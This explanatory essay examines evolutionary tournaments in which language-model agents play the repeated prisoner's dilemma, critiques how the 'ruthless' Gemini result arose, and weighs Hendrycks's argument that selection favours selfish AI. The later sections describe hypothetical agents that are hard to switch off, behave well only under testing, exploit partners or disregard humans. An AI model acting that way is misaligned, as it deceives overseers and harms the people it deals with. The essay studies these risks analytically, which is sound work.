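# What language-model tournaments imply about selection among deployed AI agents

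## The question, the game and how selection works

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also work as agents, software that acts for a person or firm (the agent's principal). Such agents already negotiate contracts, allocate computing resources and bid in markets, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026). An agent that deals with other agents repeatedly can cooperate with them or take advantage of them. To find out which approach wins, researchers have run evolutionary tournaments between language models. The agents play a game against one another, the researchers copy the high scorers and remove the low scorers, and the resulting population plays again.

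Ruthless play sometimes wins. In one tournament that Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, describe, Google's Gemini model multiplied while a trusting OpenAI model died out. "Ruthless" and "exploitative" are descriptions of conduct here, not of motive: an exploitative agent takes advantage of cooperative partners and seldom returns to cooperation after a defection. Results of this kind invite an inference about the real economy:

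1. A model family (the successive models of one developer) that exploits cooperative partners wins an evolutionary tournament.
2. What wins there resembles what spreads among deployed agents.
3. So ruthless agents will spread.

Experiments can settle the opening claim. People mostly dispute whether the agents that win tournaments resemble those that succeed in markets. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) cautiously suggests that simulated populations give insight into how deployed agents might behave in the long run, and that competition could push whole systems towards worse outcomes if aggression succeeds. Doubters reply that a basic tournament lacks four features of real markets.

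- **Reputation:** news of an agent's past conduct can reach partners who have never met it.
- **Exit:** a cheated partner can leave and find another.
- **Oversight by principals:** the person or firm behind an agent can restrict it or replace it.
- **Retraining by developers:** the company that trains a model can change its conduct in the next version, whatever the last version scored.

Payne and Alloui-Cros used a minimal tournament design, in which every agent had to play every other agent and a model saw only the record of its match with the current opponent.

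### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The game in most of these tournaments is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and they score as follows (row player's points first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores 5 points instead of 3 against a partner who cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against a partner who defects. A player therefore scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, but two defectors get 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each.

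Repetition changes the calculation, because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of around 1980 made one such strategy famous, tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. But in theory, repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, because no later round follows. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then can't change what happens in the last, so they have no reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out this argument, known as backward induction, and adds that people in long games of fixed length mostly don't follow it until the final few rounds.

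Designers of tournaments can avoid the known last round by ending each match at random. The termination probability is the chance that a match ends after any given round, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments at 10%, 25% and 75%. (They also stopped every match at 30 rounds, but even at 10% only about one match in twenty lasts that long.)

### How likely the next round must be

How high can the termination probability go before cooperation stops making sense? Take the harshest possible punishment, the strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect for the rest of the match. Write δ for the chance that another round follows, which is 1 minus the termination probability. Against a grim-trigger partner, a player who always cooperates can expect

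3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects at once, and goes on defecting, collects 5 points and then 1 point in each later round, because the partner never forgives:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from cheating. The bottom is that gain plus the 2 points a round that the cheat forgoes afterwards. With these payoffs, then, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half. Applied to the three termination probabilities, and ignoring the 30-round cap, the arithmetic comes out like this:

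| Termination probability | Chance of another round | Average rounds | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 4 | 5.33 |

The tournament in which Gemini took over was the one at 75%, where defection is what the theory recommends.

Cooperation can hold above the threshold, but it isn't guaranteed. Two players who both always defect are also in equilibrium at any value of δ, because neither gains by cooperating alone. The threshold of 0.5 also applies only to grim trigger. Tit for tat punishes more mildly, so a player can defect, accept one round of punishment and then defect again. With the same payoffs, the chance of another round must be at least two thirds to make this strategy no better than cooperating. The matches with a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each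 round exceed both thresholds.

### What selection requires

The game determines the scores. Whether high scorers also become more common is a separate matter, and the standard account of it comes from biology. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps its most commonly cited summary:

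- **Variation:** the individuals in a population differ.
- **Differential propagation** (Lewontin wrote "differential fitness"): some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
- **Heredity:** offspring resemble their parents in whatever affects their success.

While all three conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin stressed that this assumes little. Genes are not necessary, since a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents through culture, so the scheme can also apply to software. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* to meet the three conditions, partly because they thought earlier warnings about evolving AI had stayed mostly abstract.

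The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* points out that Lewontin's summary is best read as a conditional statement that if a trait meets the conditions, it should be expected to evolve. The summary does not give the direction of change, which depends on why some variants leave more copies, and Lewontin left that reason open. So someone who shows that AI agents vary, that some spread faster and that copies resemble their originals has shown that selection operates, but not yet that it favours ruthlessness.

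Heredity works differently in a tournament than in deployment. In a tournament, a new copy of Gemini is the same model, but when a developer replaces one model with the next, the developer partly chooses how closely the new model resembles the old one.

### Three ways to simulate selection

Payne and Alloui-Cros started most of their tournaments with 24 agents, two copies each of twelve kinds. After every phase, they divided each kind's average score per move by the mean across all kinds still present and squared the result. They multiplied that number by the kind's current headcount to get its headcount for the next phase, then rounded the headcounts and corrected them to keep the total at 24. Payne and Alloui-Cros say they wanted to amplify selection, and squaring does this by exaggerating differences, so large advantages compound quickly. Rounding can erase small advantages. A kind with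 two copies that scores 10% above the mean gets 2 × 1.21 = 2.42, which rounds back to 2. Ignoring the correction, it needs to score about 12% above the mean to gain a copy.

The **Moran process** changes one agent at a time. Every agent plays every other, then the program picks one to clone, with a probability proportional to its total score, and the clone replaces an agent picked at random. This repeats until only one kind is left. An eliminated kind cannot come back. Luck matters a lot in small populations, so researchers repeat the process many times and compare the results with what chance alone would produce. Zúñiga Bolívar, for instance, ran populations of 12 agents 500 times per condition. If a third of the agents start out aggressive and aggression makes no difference to scores, aggression should take over in about a third of the runs. A much higher share would suggest that selection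 favours it.

In **payoff-based imitation**, or cultural evolution, set-ups spread when users copy each other, rather than through birth and death. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, imagine 512 users, each with an AI assistant. A user compares earnings with a random peer and may switch to that peer's set-up, meaning the model and the general attitude (selfish or collective) that the peer asks it to take. The more the peer earned relative to the user, the more likely the switch, though users sometimes copy someone who earned less. They can't copy the assistant's exact strategy, because even its owner usually doesn't know it.

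The imitation model looks most like a market, but the imitation study calls its analysis "structural rather than predictive". It identifies the mixtures a population would drift towards, but not how long a real population would take to reach them. The choice of procedure may also affect who wins. Zúñiga Bolívar found mostly cooperative outcomes with the Moran process, whereas imitation in larger groups led to selfish ones, and the paper leaves open whether the selection rule or the population size explains the difference. The game could also explain it, since the imitation study used group dilemmas instead of the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

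### What gets copied, and who copies it

In a tournament, a few lines of code do the copying, but with deployed agents someone has to decide what to copy, and they have at least three options.

Selection acts partly on models, which developers produce and retire and customers adopt or drop. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, describes the "intensity of selection" as crucial for predicting outcomes. That intensity includes how quickly users adopt or discard agents and how quickly developers produce or replace them.

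Another is the system prompt, the standing instructions a firm gives a model before it starts work. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, all the agents ran on the same model and only their prompts differed. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt. Pilgrim and colleagues liken this to principals who try out different prompts, drop the poor ones and copy the good ones.

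The last is a user's choice of product and of the broad instructions to give it, as in the imitation model. One set-up becomes more common because people switch to it, while the software stays the same.

In all three cases the copier is a person or an organisation, so an agent's fitness (whatever determines how many copies of it exist in the next round) depends on what that copier can see and cares about. A tournament defines fitness as the score. A firm might consider profit, but also price, complaints or legal exposure.

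Selection on prompts and selection on models could favour opposite traits. Lewontin describes a fungus, *Aspergillus*, in which a mutant particle has the advantage inside the cell, while selection between whole organisms favours the normal form. Similarly, users might share an aggressive prompt that works well on one model, and the model's developer might lose customers or retrain the model as a result.

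### Beating rivals and doing well

A player can outscore its partner and still earn less than it would have by cooperating. In the 2025 experiments by Willis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o wrote strategies under instructions to be aggressive or cooperative. When an aggressive strategy met a cooperative one, it averaged 2.09 points a round and its partner averaged 1.55. The aggressive strategy's score was about 30% below the 3.00 that two cooperative strategies each earned when they met.

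Which strategy scores higher on average depends on how common each one is. Two aggressive strategies earned 1.81 each when they played each other. Suppose for simplicity that a population contains only these two kinds of agent. The four payoffs just given imply that an aggressive agent then has the higher average score only if more than about 78% of its opponents are also aggressive. Below that level, cooperators earn enough from one another to score higher on average, even though they lose every encounter with an aggressor, so a strategy can win more matches without spreading.

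Conversely, models with nearly equal average earnings can have opposite fates. In the tournament at 75%, Gemini averaged 2.207 points a move and spread, while OpenAI's model averaged 2.171 and disappeared. Payne and Alloui-Cros explain that Gemini only had to beat the population's average in each phase. The two figures also cover different periods. OpenAI's model was gone by the third phase, whereas Gemini's average includes late phases, when its spread had displaced the cooperators it profited from. In those phases it mostly met copies of itself and presumably earned little more than 1 point a move.

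All three simulations reward relative success. Two have a fixed number of places, and in the third a user switches because somebody else did better. A firm choosing an agent may care only whether it makes money, not whether it makes more than a competitor's. For that firm, 2.207 and 2.171 would be practically the same.

One kind of agent can also spread without reducing the number of another. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. The strain that divides faster gains share, while the slower one keeps growing. An expanding market for agents could work like this for some time, with ruthless agents gaining share while the number of cooperative ones also rises. This can't happen in a tournament with 24 places, where one kind of agent can gain places only if another loses them.

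## What the tournaments with Gemini, OpenAI and Claude models found

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments, each only once. A Gemini model took over the population in one. In the other six, no language model gained more than two places, and in four of those a hand-coded strategy gained more than any language model.

### The seven tournaments

Six tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of a Gemini model, an OpenAI model and ten hand-coded strategies. Tit for tat and grim trigger were among the ten. So were two relatives of tit for tat: generous tit for tat, which sometimes lets a defection pass, and suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its partner's previous move. The remaining six worked like this:

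- Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one.
- Gradual punishes each further defection for longer than the one before.
- Prober defects early to find out whether its partner retaliates.
- The Bayesian strategy uses the moves so far to estimate what kind of partner it faces, and adjusts.
- Alternator cooperates and defects in turn.
- Random picks its moves by chance.

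The last tournament, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call the "LLM Showdown", had 20 agents: four copies each of a Gemini model, an OpenAI model, a Claude model from Anthropic, the Bayesian strategy and Random.

Each tournament had five phases, with selection after each of the first four. Before each move, a model received the payoffs, the history of the match, the termination probability and an instruction to maximise its score. It wrote a short explanation, then chose its move. The models made 31,949 moves across the seven tournaments.

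Payne and Alloui-Cros called their older pair of models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, "basic" and the newer pair, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, "advanced". They added Claude 3 Haiku for the Showdown. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* noted that these models were relatively small and sometimes old, and that it was unclear whether much more advanced ones would show the same patterns. Newer models have since replaced all five.

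### Which agents multiplied

The table shows the number of copies in the fifth phase. Each kind started with two copies, or four in the Showdown.

| Tournament | Gemini | OpenAI | Most successful hand-coded strategies | Died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic models, 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift 6; grim trigger 5 | Alternator, Prober, Random, suspicious tit for tat |
| Basic models, 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit for tat 3 | None |
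| Advanced models, 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian 7 | Alternator, Random |
| Advanced models, 25% | 2 | 2 | All 2 | None |
| Advanced models, 75% | 16 | 0 | Suspicious tit for tat 8 | All others |
| Advanced models, 10%, with Random put back in | 3 | 2 | Bayesian 4; generous tit for tat 4 | Alternator, Prober, suspicious tit for tat |
| Showdown, 10% (Claude 5) | 6 | 3 | Bayesian 6 | Random |

The only takeover was by Gemini, when each round had a 75% chance of being the last. This was the only condition in which the chance of another round was below the 0.5 that cooperation needs. Gemini went from 2 copies to 4, 8, 17 and finally 16. Suspicious tit for tat, a strategy that takes only a few lines of code, grew almost as fast at first, with 2, 4 and 7 copies in the first three phases. Both usually defect in the opening round, and in this condition three in four matches end after that round. Most of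 the other strategies open with cooperation, so both could exploit them. By the fourth phase only Gemini and suspicious tit for tat were left, and nearly every match consisted of mutual defection.

Gemini's skill at reading opponents probably contributed little to this. About 70% of the sampled explanations it wrote during the 75% tournament contained no guess about the opponent. An agent that always defected would have done about as well.

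The 10% tournaments had more varied outcomes. Among the basic models' opponents, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift did best, which Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute partly to how often the basic Gemini model defected. In the tournament with the advanced models, OpenAI's model gained a copy, which they attribute to its steady cooperation. The biggest winner was the Bayesian strategy, which they describe as exploiting partners it judges to be weak. In the Showdown, it returned to cooperation only 3.6% of the time after a partner had exploited it. Long matches therefore did not simply reward cooperation, even though Gemini did not take over in them.

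Payne and Alloui-Cros's written account doesn't match their population tables in two places. They write that the basic OpenAI model declined at 25% and blame its excessive cooperation, but their table shows two copies of it in every phase. Prober was the strategy that lost a copy. They also write that Gemini finished with four copies to OpenAI's two in the tournament where they kept reintroducing a Random agent, but the table shows three to two.

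A difference between two and three copies means little in a single run. Match lengths were random, and three of the hand-coded strategies choose partly by chance, so a repeat could easily have reversed it. The 75% result is more reliable than the others because the margin was large and game theory predicts the direction.

### What squaring and rounding did

The squaring and rounding in the update rule also shaped these numbers. The number that the program squared was a kind's relative score, its average score divided by the mean. Suppose that two kinds have two copies each, and that one scores 20% above the mean while the other scores 20% below:

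2 × 1.2² = 2.88, which rounds to 3

2 × 0.8² = 1.28, which rounds to 1

Without squaring, the results would be 2.4 and 1.6, which both round to two, so each kind would keep two copies. Squaring instead gives one kind three times as many copies as the other after one phase.

The relative score at which a kind gains or loses a copy depends on how many copies it has. A kind with n copies gains one when its relative score reaches √(1 + 1/(2n)) and loses one when that score falls below √(1 − 1/(2n)).

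| Copies | Score needed to gain a copy | Score at which it loses a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8% above the mean | 13.4% below |
| 4 | 6.1% above | 6.5% below |
| 8 | 3.1% above | 3.2% below |
| 16 | 1.6% above | 1.6% below |

Once a kind of agent has gained copies, it can gain more with a smaller scoring advantage than it needed before. A kind with two copies can score somewhat worse than its rivals in every phase without ever losing a copy.

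In the 25% tournament with the advanced models, every kind of agent kept the same number of copies, including Random, which plays by chance. Payne and Alloui-Cros call 25% an "equilibrium sweet spot" that punishes naive strategies but lets cooperation persist. Since Random kept both its copies, a likelier explanation is that the scores were too close together to change the makeup of a population of 24. The same scores could have changed a population of 2,400 a good deal.

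At 75% the difficulty is the opposite. Gemini and OpenAI's model averaged 2.207 and 2.171 points a move, a difference of less than 2%, and a gap that small in a single phase wouldn't have changed the number of copies of either model. Gemini's average was only the fourth highest. To go from two copies to four by rounding alone, Gemini had to score about 32% above the mean in the first phase.

The adjustment that kept the total fixed after rounding may have affected the results more than its role suggests. OpenAI's model lost both its copies at once after the second phase. Rounding alone would have removed both only if the model had scored less than half the mean, which is hard to reconcile with its average of 2.171 over the only two phases it played. More likely, it lost one copy because of its low score and the other because of the adjustment. Its numbers would probably have fallen anyway,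 so the adjustment would have affected how quickly it died out more than whether it did.

In the Showdown, the adjustment could have decided the ranking. Before the third round of selection, Claude had four copies, Gemini, OpenAI's model and the Bayesian strategy had five each, and Random had one. Suppose, for illustration, that Random scored half as much as each of the others and that the others scored the same. The rule would then give Claude 5 copies, the other three 6 each and Random none, which makes 23 agents for 20 places. The recorded result was 5 for Claude, 6 for Gemini, 6 for the Bayesian strategy and 3 for OpenAI's model. This is what would remain if the program took all three surplus copies from OpenAI's model. Other scores could have led to the same result, but OpenAI's last place among the three companies is still only weak evidence that its model played worse.

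### What "ruthless" describes

Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini "strategically ruthless", and journalists repeated the phrase. 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say* noted that their paper had not yet been peer-reviewed. It also reported that Gemini won the Showdown, though Gemini tied with the Bayesian strategy.

The best evidence on the label is what Payne and Alloui-Cros call a strategic fingerprint. They counted how often a model cooperated after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The figures for the advanced models and Claude, in per cent, were:

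| Model and tournament | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 10% | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini, 25% | 98.1 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Gemini, 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini, Showdown | 99.2 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| OpenAI, 10% | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| OpenAI, 25% | 99.5 | 18.5 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
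| OpenAI, 75% | 100 | 16.7 | no cases | no cases |
| OpenAI, Showdown | 99.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude, Showdown | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |

Gemini almost never broke off mutual cooperation, except at 75%. It differed from the other models mainly in what it did after either player defected. It seldom cooperated in the round after a partner exploited it. Tit for tat, the standard example of a cooperative strategy, never cooperates right after a partner's defection either, so this alone doesn't make an agent ruthless. "Ruthless" better describes what Gemini did after defecting against a cooperating partner. It defected again about 80% of the time or more, while Claude went back to cooperating in most such cases.

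In the longer matches, Gemini mostly cooperated, but it was unforgiving and sometimes took advantage of a partner. At 10%, it cooperated in 85% of its moves, compared with 88% for OpenAI's model. At 25%, the figures were 77% and 87%.

At 75%, Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves. It never cooperated after any of the four possible results of a round, so its few cooperative moves must all have been opening moves. This is exploitation, but the prompt told the model to maximise its score, and exploitation is the best way to do that in matches that short. Under the same instruction, OpenAI's model cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and never defected first.

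Defecting lowered scores when matches were long. Against grim trigger, with a 10% chance of the match ending after each round, the advanced Gemini model cooperated 70% of the time and averaged 21.9 points a match over 20 matches. A player who always cooperated could have expected nearly 29, allowing for the 30-round limit. Luck in the length of the matches could account for some of the difference, but grim trigger responds to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match, which can reduce the other player's score in every later round.

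Gemini's cooperation rate was highest in the Showdown, at 92.5%. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini recognised it was facing other sophisticated agents and not simple programs. A simpler explanation is that the Showdown left out Prober, Alternator and suspicious tit for tat, which all defect without provocation, so Gemini had fewer defections to respond to. The models also had no information about their opponents beyond the moves in the current match.

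Gemini's basic and advanced models differed more from each other than some models from different companies did, so the basic model's behavior was a poor guide to its successor's. At 10%, the basic model cooperated 63% of the time and the advanced model 85%. At 25%, the rates were 47% and 77%.

### How much depends on the prompt

A single sentence in the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B (a Meta model) in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. They called the two moves L and R so that the wording would not reveal which game it was. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the opening round, and 50 times after each possible result of the previous round.

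With no further instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro played much as the smaller Gemini models had. It always cooperated after mutual cooperation, never after its partner had exploited it, and only once in 50 trials after it had exploited its partner. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated except when its partner had just exploited it. When Pal and colleagues added the line "Maximize your own number of points," Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o almost always defected, whatever had happened in the previous round. GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated with partners who cooperated.

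Claude had been the most forgiving model in the Showdown, so its switch suggests that such rates aren't fixed traits of a model. But the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Payne and Alloui-Cros also told their models to maximise their score, and in the longer matches the models mostly cooperated anyway. Those models saw the whole history of the match and wrote an explanation before each move, whereas Pal and colleagues showed only the previous round and asked for a single letter. The experiments also used different models, and any of these differences could explain the gap. In both, a cooperation rate describes a model under a particular prompt, and a principal who writes different instructions may get an agent that behaves very differently.

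### Sensitivity to the length of the match

The two advanced models responded in opposite ways to the same 75% termination probability. To find out why, Payne and Alloui-Cros drew a random tenth of all the explanations and had two other language models label whether each one mentioned how long the match might last and whether it included a guess about the opponent. Where the two labellers agreed, Gemini had mentioned the length of the match in 146 of 148 explanations at 75%, and OpenAI's model in 3 of 10. The sample for OpenAI's model is small because the model disappeared so early.

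Models did not always defect when they noted that a match was likely to be short. In one explanation, OpenAI's model cited the 75% chance that the match would end, but chose to cooperate because this could build trust if the game went on.

Payne and Alloui-Cros believe that the explanations helped to produce the moves and weren't just written to justify them. Their most interesting evidence comes from the 146 explanations in which Gemini mentioned the length of the match. Gemini cooperated in only one of these cases, and there it gave the expected length as four rounds instead of the correct 1.33. Four rounds would be correct if the match had a 25% chance of ending after each round, and cooperating makes sense at that level. The move is therefore consistent with the mistaken calculation having guided the choice, but one example can't rule out that the model was already going to cooperate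 and wrote the explanation to fit.

They also argue that the models were reasoning rather than reciting what they had learned about a famous game, because they played differently even though all had presumably been trained on the same literature. This argument is weaker, since differences in training could lead two models to repeat different lessons from the same texts.

Whatever the mechanism, Gemini defected in response to the stated 75%, since it cooperated in most of its moves when the stated figure was 10% or 25%. The trait that won is therefore better described as adjusting to short matches than as a general readiness to exploit. The trait isn't unique to Google's models either. In *Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?*, a later set of tournaments with 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, only OpenAI's GPT-5-mini showed a sophisticated adjustment to match length.

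### Which model to choose as an agent

Based on the tournament in which they kept reintroducing a Random agent, Payne and Alloui-Cros write that someone who needed a model to act for them in uncertain times "would pick Gemini", because it is more flexible than the OpenAI model. Gemini did adapt in that tournament. It returned to cooperation 11% of the time after a partner exploited it, up from 3.4% in the ordinary tournament at 10%, and it averaged 2.825 points a move to the OpenAI model's 2.745.

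That advantage is about 3% and comes from one run. In the ordinary tournament at 10%, OpenAI's model had the higher average, 2.803 to 2.793, and finished with more copies. In the tournament behind the recommendation, the Bayesian strategy and generous tit for tat both outgrew the two models. The case for Gemini is much stronger for a principal who expects brief dealings with trusting partners, since Gemini had a decisive advantage over OpenAI's model only in the 75% tournament.

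The recommendation also involves selection by human choice, which the tournaments left out. Their program copied agents according to score. If principals followed the recommendation, Gemini would spread because people had heard that it gets good results, even if the agents they replaced had been earning almost as much.

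## The case that competition will spread ruthless agents

Principals who followed that recommendation would choose an agent for its earnings, and none of them would have to want a ruthless one. The case for expecting ruthless agents to spread depends on the idea that competition can favour conduct nobody intended. Economists made this argument about firms long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Markets that select without intent

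Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that firms don't need to work out the most profitable course for a market to favour it. Firms act partly by guesswork and partly by copying others, and only the profitable ones stay in business, whatever their owners intended. Pilgrim and colleagues cite Alchian for the idea that selection works on agents that are unaware of it. They never told the agents in their simulated market how the market paid or that agents could go bankrupt, so the agents couldn't have schemed to survive.

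In Alchian's account, a firm needs only some profit to survive, so where margins are comfortable, an honest firm can earn less than a dishonest rival and stay in business.

Andrei Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) deals with markets where margins are thin, and child labour is one of its examples. An employer who hires children pays lower wages and can charge lower prices. A competitor who refuses has higher costs and, once prices have fallen, must either hire children too or lose business. The employers who hire children may be no greedier than the ones who don't. Competition has this effect only when the conduct cuts costs and customers are unwilling to pay extra to avoid it. Shleifer also thought competition would probably improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer societies can better afford ethical behaviour.

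Neither economist was writing about AI, but their argument extends easily to AI agents. If an agent gets parts more cheaply by misleading suppliers, its owner can undercut competitors, who then have a reason to use a similar agent.

### Hendrycks's argument

The fullest version of the case for AI comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He combines two claims:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape AI systems.
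2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Even if some developers built altruistic agents, others would build less altruistic ones that outcompeted them.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require selfish intent. Lions that kill cubs fathered by other males have more offspring of their own, and the behaviour persists for that reason alone.

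This definition covers much more than ruthlessness towards trading partners. Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts AIs as selfish when they help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. An agent could do both without ever cheating anyone, so one can accept Hendrycks's conclusion and still doubt that agents will spread by exploiting cooperative partners.

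### Whether AI systems meet the conditions for selection

Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's three conditions, and calls heredity "retention". He expects variation because many organisations will adapt agents to their own purposes, and some will set weaker limits. For example, one company might tell its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible one might tell its agent not to get caught breaking it. He thinks it highly improbable that a single trustworthy laboratory will instead dominate the market and shape nearly every advanced agent.

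The tournaments support this part of his argument well. In the shortest matches, the Gemini model almost always defected and the OpenAI model almost always cooperated, even though both had the same instructions. Competing products can evidently differ greatly in how they treat a partner.

Retention is easy to satisfy on Hendrycks's account. Developers can copy an agent or build a new one from an old one. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. He adds that selection doesn't require exact copying, and cites the Price equation, a general description of how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its standard form it reads

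w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is how much of a trait an agent has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks the population average. The covariance term, Cov(w, z), is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term measures how much those copies differ from their originals.

Hendrycks is right that the equation doesn't require perfect copies, but the last term can outweigh the covariance. Suppose 20 agents in a population of 100 are ruthless, and each leaves 1.2 copies on average, while every other agent leaves one. The ruthless share rises from 20% to 24 out of 104, or about 23%. Now suppose developers correct one in five of the ruthless copies. The share falls to about 18%, even though ruthless agents still leave more copies than the others. In a tournament the last term is zero, because the copies are exact. Hendrycks's argument depends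 on the term being small in the real economy too, or at least not working against selfishness.

On differences in fitness, he expects people to adopt agents that are useful, but also agents that only appear useful. An agent that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, and an agent with more influence can get itself adopted more widely. In most of these examples the agent harms its own user, who would have a reason to replace it on finding out. In the tournaments, the exploiting agent harms its partner and earns more for its user, who might know exactly what it does and keep it for that reason.

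### Where the pressure comes from

Hendrycks expects the pressure to come from rivalry between companies and between states. In his scenario, which he stresses is speculative, firms first check an AI system's work carefully. After months without a correction, they drop the checks to save money. They then replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals, such as running a whole marketing campaign, and give the system access to bank accounts or the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to do this fall behind their competitors.

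Speed would add to the pressure, because selection depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years. Hendrycks thinks AI systems that design their successors could go through many generations in minutes, which would leave people little chance to intervene between them.

He cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and soon surpassed such programs, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers neither planned nor predicted. This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that buyers preferred systems that cheat, since an opaque model can still be fair.

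In their study of imitation, Willis and colleagues mention an example closer to the tournaments. Automated crawlers competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and overloaded some of the sites until they went offline. Aggressive collection benefited the crawlers' operators but harmed the websites, which roughly fits Shleifer's mechanism.

Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks lists selection pressures as one of seven risk factors. Their point about the intensity of selection also applies to Hendrycks's argument, which requires rivalry between firms to have enough effect on which agents people keep to matter alongside everything else that guides the choice. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition and so stop the process.

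### Why selection would favour selfish traits

Hendrycks's main argument here is that weaker limits give an agent more options. An agent told to avoid getting caught can obey the law almost all the time and still take an illegal gain when it is unlikely to be caught, while an agent told never to break the law must pass up every such gain. He concludes that agents with weaker limits will generally outperform agents with stronger ones.

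The reasoning is sound for an agent that judges risks well and whose partners can't tell which limits it has. If partners can tell, some may refuse to deal with it or demand better terms. An agent may also use its extra freedom badly, as the newer Gemini model seems to have done in long matches against grim trigger.

Hendrycks also argues that punishment removes selfish behaviour only where someone can see it. Human societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating either, partly because some people restrain themselves only when they might be caught. Volkswagen's engineers fitted cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and allowed more in ordinary driving. If developers remove every agent that misbehaves in testing, some that remain may misbehave afterwards.

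The Gemini results show that tests can miss how an agent behaves even when the agent conceals nothing. A developer who tested the newer model only in long matches would have seen a mostly cooperative agent and missed how it plays in short ones, even though the model openly gave match length as the reason for its play.

Biology also has many examples of cooperation, and Hendrycks considers the mechanisms that could produce it in AI. Reciprocity is the most relevant to a repeated game. He accepts that it could emerge between AI agents, because they would have something to offer each other, but he doubts that it would protect people. An agent far more capable than any human would gain little by cooperating with us, just as humans seldom cooperate with ravens. He expects favouritism towards relatives to work against people too, since AI systems would resemble one another more than they resemble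 us.

Tournaments measure how AI agents treat other AI agents, while Hendrycks is mostly worried about how they will treat humans, so he could still be right even if cooperative models won every tournament. The 75% tournament does bear on his argument indirectly. Its matches were so short that the partner probably wouldn't be there to return a favour, which removed the reason to cooperate. In the future Hendrycks describes, AI agents would similarly have no reason to cooperate with people, because people would have nothing worthwhile to give in return.

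He also draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith's point that a population of only altruists is unstable, since selfish individuals can take advantage of it. This doesn't establish that selfish agents take over, because a mixed population, or one of cooperators who retaliate, could still be stable.

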